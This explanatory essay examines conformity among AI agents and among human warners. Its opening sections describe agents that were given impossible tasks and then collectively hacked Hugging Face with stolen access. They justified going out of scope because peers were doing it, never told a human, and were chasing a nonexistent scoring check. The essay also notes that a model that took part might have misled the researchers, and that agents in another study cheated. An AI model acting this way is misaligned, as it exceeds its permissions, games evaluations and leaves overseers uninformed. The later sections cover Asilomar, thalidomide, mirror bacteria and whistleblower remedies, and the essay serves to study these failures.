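The researchers did not have time to check this sorting closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their reading, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered telling a human what others were doing, and none did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. Some raised the matter on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

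Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* compares the agents to people swept up in a mob. The table only partly supports that comparison, since almost every agent had something to gain for itself and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But some agents volunteered, for the group's sake, for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, sometimes after others had pressed them to keep a promise. Alex Mallen, a Redwood Research researcher who was not involved in the investigation, told Gizmodo that the degree of altruism surprised him.

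### The objections that agents obeyed

At least one agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but a few objections had an immediate effect.

In one case, an agent considered e-mailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data. It worried that this might be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the message, and the first obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face, so its firm view about deceiving a person by e-mail had not stopped it from attacking a company.

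Agents also listened to warnings about harm to themselves. When one agent tried a risky experiment on its own run and fell silent, the others grew more worried over ten minutes, then told everyone not to repeat it. Agents became much more careful about that kind of experiment. That evening, another agent called for a different experiment to stop after several volunteers had gone quiet.

Each successful objection concerned one specific act, and the group could obey it with little disruption. An agent that accepted the e-mail veto could carry on with the rest of the attack. The alarms even served the group's purpose, which required working agents. Stopping the attack would have meant giving up what nearly all the agents were there to do. The agents had also developed customs for calling a halt, but these were weaker than they sound. One agent announced a plan and promised to drop it if anybody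 objected, then waited only about 40 seconds.

### A threshold model with two data points

The number of agents attacking Hugging Face rose steeply over about ten hours on 11 July. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were working on the attack when one of them announced a way in, and by the afternoon more than 90 per cent were. This looks like the spread that Granovetter's and Kuran's threshold models describe, in which each agent that joins brings in others that were waiting for more to join first.

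In simulations of Kuran's model, the share of agents breaking the rule rises from 20 to 90 per cent in about 20 minutes if all agents have the same threshold, because the level of rule-breaking that prompts one agent to join prompts them all. If thresholds vary widely, the same rise takes about 13 hours. The actual rise took much closer to 13 hours, which would suggest that the agents differed in how readily they followed others, although almost all were copies of one model.

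But the published record gives only two points on the curve, and many models could fit both. The time scale is also a guess, because it assumes that agents reconsider every seven minutes, which is how long one agent took to copy another's way of organising messages. The board did not display how many agents had joined, so agents could not have been responding to an accurate count.

News about the attack explains the rise in participation at least as well as the number of agents already taking part. Participation rose after a way in was announced, and again around midday as agents tried to get deeper access. An agent that didn't care how many others had joined might have joined at either point because the attack had begun to look useful. Even identical agents could have joined over several hours if they finished their other work at different times. Telling these explanations apart would require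 a record of what each agent had read just before it joined.

### How far this resembles human conformity

Asch's students had no reason to prefer the wrong line except that everyone else had named it. Most agents in the Hugging Face attack were already looking for a way round their impossible tasks, so the other agents mainly gave them a method and an excuse. Some may also have been obeying messages that looked like instructions, which is different from copying a crowd. They received assignments on the board, and one OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases.

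Asch's students made far fewer errors when they had an ally, but models respond differently. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models, telling each which participants belonged to its own group. An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, the model followed the wrong majority 21.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent with no ally. Asking models to reason before they answered removed most of these effects. Even so, a developer can't assume that one dissenting agent will make the others less likely to conform, as one dissenting person often does.

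Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which may be their greatest difference from a human crowd. If thirty climbing clubs reach their findings independently and each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority will almost always be right. If thirty copies of one model always err together, the majority is wrong as often as a single copy, so their agreement adds no evidence.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased model, and their most serious mistake was a shared belief that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained their answers. They had worked out the answers they needed within hours of setting up the board, but spent days trying to get round this check. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that no such check existed, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed, and would have had no reason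 to attack Hugging Face. They had taken the belief from the same published paper and repeated it to one another on the board, so agreement among hundreds of agents was hardly better evidence than one agent's belief.

Copies of the same model do not always act alike, though. The 100 agents in DeepMind's study all ran the same model with the same instructions, yet 14 cheated and 24 protested. The difference is probably due partly to chance and partly to what each agent had read or lost before it decided.

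## When a few people have stopped a practice

Warnings from a few people sometimes work. Biologists suspended part of their own research in 1974, and a drug reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s. Since 2024, scientists have persuaded one another not to build a new kind of bacterium. None of them could prove that going ahead would be a disaster.

### The recombinant DNA pause

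In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the course's teacher, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he feared it could spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the plan. Berg saw no real danger at first, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

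Berg's decision to give up his tumour virus work did not protect anybody for long. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others used plasmids, small rings of DNA, to carry foreign genes into bacteria, and other scientists began asking for the plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them wanted to do exactly the work that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked".

In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some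 worthwhile experiments might never happen. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many scientists were dismayed, but everyone observed the pause.

The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. Participants argued over a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. A large majority agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists precautions ranging from laboratory coats to airlocks and compulsory showers. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, stayed off limits.

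In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines. For some experiments, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research in the United States, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists who followed them no longer had to worry much about falling behind colleagues who didn't.

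The system worked less well once the research could make money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the guidelines while racing to clone the insulin gene. Berg doubted that a conference like Asilomar could settle later disputes, in which economic interests and religious convictions were much stronger.

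### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that a German company had launched three years earlier. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. By law at the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly, although the company kept pressing her and complained to her superiors.

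That December a doctor named Leslie Florence wrote to the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed tingling in their feet and hands, cramps and unsteadiness after taking thalidomide for months, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Kelsey asked Richardson-Merrell about nerve damage and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, though she had no reports of birth defects. The German doctor Widukind Lenz connected the drug with babies born without arms only in November 1961, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. The company withdrew its application the following March.

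Thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. In the United States, 17 children are known to have been harmed. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that Richardson-Merrell had given to doctors for what it called trials. Kelsey had no power to stop these trials.

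Florence's letter allows an unusually good test of the burden of proof, because doctors in Britain could read the same evidence as Kelsey. Companies in Britain could sell a medicine without official approval, so critics had to show that thalidomide was harmful, and it stayed on sale there until late 1961. In the United States, the company had to show that the drug was safe. That rule still depended on a stubborn reviewer, because a more trusting one could have let the 60 days run out.

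### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one form of most of them. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but The New York Times (2024) reported that 38 scientists called in December 2024 for a ban on research that could lead to one. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all and cause fatal infections in people, animals and crops.

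Some of the 38 had been trying to build such cells themselves. Kate Adamala had worked towards them before she came to fear irreversible ecological damage, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. They had little to give up, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants for building mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total. Scientists who study single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines, could carry on because a molecule can't reproduce.

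Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in February 2025 and then signed a further statement that anyone who wants to build mirror life should have to show convincingly that it poses no severe risk. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that there were still no groups known to be working on it in July 2026.

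Building a mirror bacterium would probably take another 10 to 30 years, so nobody has yet had to resist much temptation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some people may try anyway, because they reject the science, believe they can control the risk or want a weapon. Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. AI developers, by contrast, have made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do.

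The danger is also uncertain. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect mirror bacteria to grow slowly for lack of suitable food, and say that some immune defences and antibiotics should still work against them. But they think no laboratory could contain the bacteria safely enough, since a single escape might be impossible to reverse. Sweere works for an organisation that grew out of the 38 scientists' campaign. According to *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, the discussion has so far focused mostly on the dangers.

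### What the three cases had in common

| | Recombinant DNA | Thalidomide in the United States | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was already committed | A few laboratories, with no products | One company, with a drug already on sale abroad | A few researchers, with small grants |
| Who had to prove what | Scientists had to show that they could contain the risk | The company had to show that the drug was safe | Anyone who wants to build one has to show that it is safe |
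| Whether the warners could block it | Not legally, but they led the field, and the NIH could later cut off funding | Yes | Not legally, but they include people who had tried to build one |
| What stopping cost | Seven months' delay, then stricter rules | The company's sales, and one more choice of sedative | A distant research goal |

In each case, the practice had hardly begun in the place where people tried to stop it. Few people had built a career or a business on it, and nobody could point to years of success. Warnings among AI agents likewise worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat. By contrast, when the March 2023 letter on AI appeared, OpenAI already had a hugely popular product, its rivals were rushing to match it, and no official could refuse any of them permission.

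But these cases were chosen because the warning worked, so their common features may matter less than they appear to. Leon Ray objected to the shuttle's booster joint more than two years before the first flight, and NASA flew with it anyway. To find out how much an early warning helps, someone would have to list warnings without knowing how they turned out, then count how many of the early ones succeeded.

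### How a minority can win

Most people who warn about a risky practice have neither Kelsey's power nor Berg's standing. In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici, with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, tested whether a minority could persuade others just by being consistent. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were accomplices. When the accomplices called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.4 per cent of the time, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the accomplices called only 24 of the slides green, the others did so 1.25 per cent of the time. In groups without accomplices, people almost never said "green".

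A minority that wavered had almost no influence, and even a consistent one changed only about one answer in 12, compared with more than one in three for Asch's unanimous majorities. The slides were blue, so the people the minority persuaded were wrong. Someone who warns consistently may be more persuasive without being more likely to be right.

In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues studied how large a minority must be to overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, people were paired up, shown a picture of a face and asked to name it. They earned money if they both chose the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, accomplices joined and always used a different one. Most of the others switched to the new name when accomplices made up about a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities failed to change the group's choice. In one case,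 a single extra accomplice was enough to turn failure into success.

By that figure, Ana would need four allies in a club of 20. But nobody in the experiment cared which name won, and everyone was paid to agree with others. Climbers who save ten minutes by skipping the anchor check have a reason to keep skipping it. The predicted threshold also depends on how many past rounds people remember, so a quarter is not a general rule. The same process could also make a careful club less safe, if a quarter of its members always refused to check.

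### What organisations can do

Warners would need less persistence if organisations were better at hearing them. The table lists six remedies and the obstacle each one addresses.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Does it help if rivals carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop work | People who see the danger cannot act on it | No |
| Safety staff outside the production line | Production pressure and structural secrecy | No, because the organisation as a whole still competes |
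| Confidential incident reports | Near misses that nobody else hears about | Only by showing rivals the danger too |
| Imagining the failure beforehand | False confidence from a clean record | No |
| Protecting sincere dissenters | Unanimity and hidden doubts | No |
| Conditions fixed before deployment | Slipping standards and a reversed burden of proof | Only if they bind the rivals too |

Barkett and colleagues recommend versions of all six for AI developers but have not tested them at AI companies. The evidence for them comes from other fields and is uneven.

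Authority to stop work was decisive in Kelsey's case because stopping it was her job. That authority helps less when using it means interrupting colleagues. Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the right to halt an unsafe job, but nobody used it to prevent the explosion that killed 11 of them in 2010. People who are unsure of a danger and expect blame for a false alarm may not feel free to use such a right.

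After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA created one, but within about two years a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had moved much of its power to managers at NASA's centres. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely.

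Their objection at least reached the person who decided, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objection in 1986, but they could only advise him. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to let safety staff halt deployment and to bar managers under pressure to ship from overriding them.

The best-known system for reporting incidents was set up after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the US aviation regulator created a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Staff remove names from the reports, and the regulator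 usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

Pilots and others have since sent in more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer over the same period, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the added safety is due to the reports. The reports are also a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, but they do let one airline learn from another's narrow escape.

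The psychologist Gary Klein proposed an easier remedy, the premortem. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has failed and write down why. Doubters can then raise a problem without seeming disloyal, because everyone has to find one. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. The experiment did not test whether they spotted the real weaknesses, and a premortem would also reduce people's confidence in a good plan.

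Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who has to argue against whatever the group prefers. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared three versions of this role with a person who sincerely disagreed. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with any of the devil's advocates. Perhaps people think less hard about an objection when they know the speaker is acting. This was a laboratory discussion, so it shows little about decisions where colleagues' jobs are at stake. But it suggests that a company that drives out its real critics can't replace them by appointing a devil's advocate.

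### What exists for AI

California and the European Union both protect some people who warn about AI. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. The ban on punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only if they report to certain officials or to people with authority inside the company. The law does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Jacob Coxon's posts on X would not be protected, and the messages to METR at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed might not be either.

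Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The directive also covers contractors, and it allows whistleblowers to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act. But it only protects people who report breaches of the law. When a standard has drifted, the practice someone warns about may be legal, as it was at NASA.

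Outside evaluators can also make warnings public, as METR has done in its reviews, but the company still decides what they see. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer. The EU's AI Act partly provides for this by letting the EU's AI Office demand access to a model to test it.

Setting conditions before deployment can stop a company from redefining what counts as safe once a product is ready. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. Barkett and colleagues think the default matters most. A company should need evidence of safety to move to the next stage of a release,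 as Richardson-Merrell did, rather than being free to proceed unless someone finds evidence of danger.

A law applies to every developer in its market, so it can reduce competitive pressure in a way that a company's own reforms cannot. But none of these laws requires anyone to slow down, so a company that fears being overtaken still has the same reason to hurry.

### When stopping is the mistake

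A rule that stopped thalidomide will also delay drugs that are safe. Raposo (2019), in *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)*, points out that under strict approval some medicines reach the patients who need them too late or not at all. Suppose a regulator holds back 20 new drugs for a year of extra tests. Nineteen are safe, and each would have saved 100 lives in that year. The tests reveal that the other would have killed 3,000 people. The delay causes 1,900 deaths and prevents 3,000. If the dangerous drug would have killed only 1,000 people, the delay does more harm than good. The public may never notice that harm, because it is much easier to identify people a drug killed than people who died waiting for one.

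The recombinant DNA pause was probably unnecessary. Berg wrote in 2004 that hundreds of millions of experiments had produced no known hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk at all had been right. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and the mistake did little harm because it was easy to correct. The Asilomar participants had said from the start that the dangers might prove smaller than they feared, and the NIH guidelines included a procedure for revising them.

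Regulators relaxed the rules step by step, as NASA had done with its seals. But scientists had studied the modified organisms and found them harmless, while NASA's engineers kept finding damage to the seals. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) report that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.
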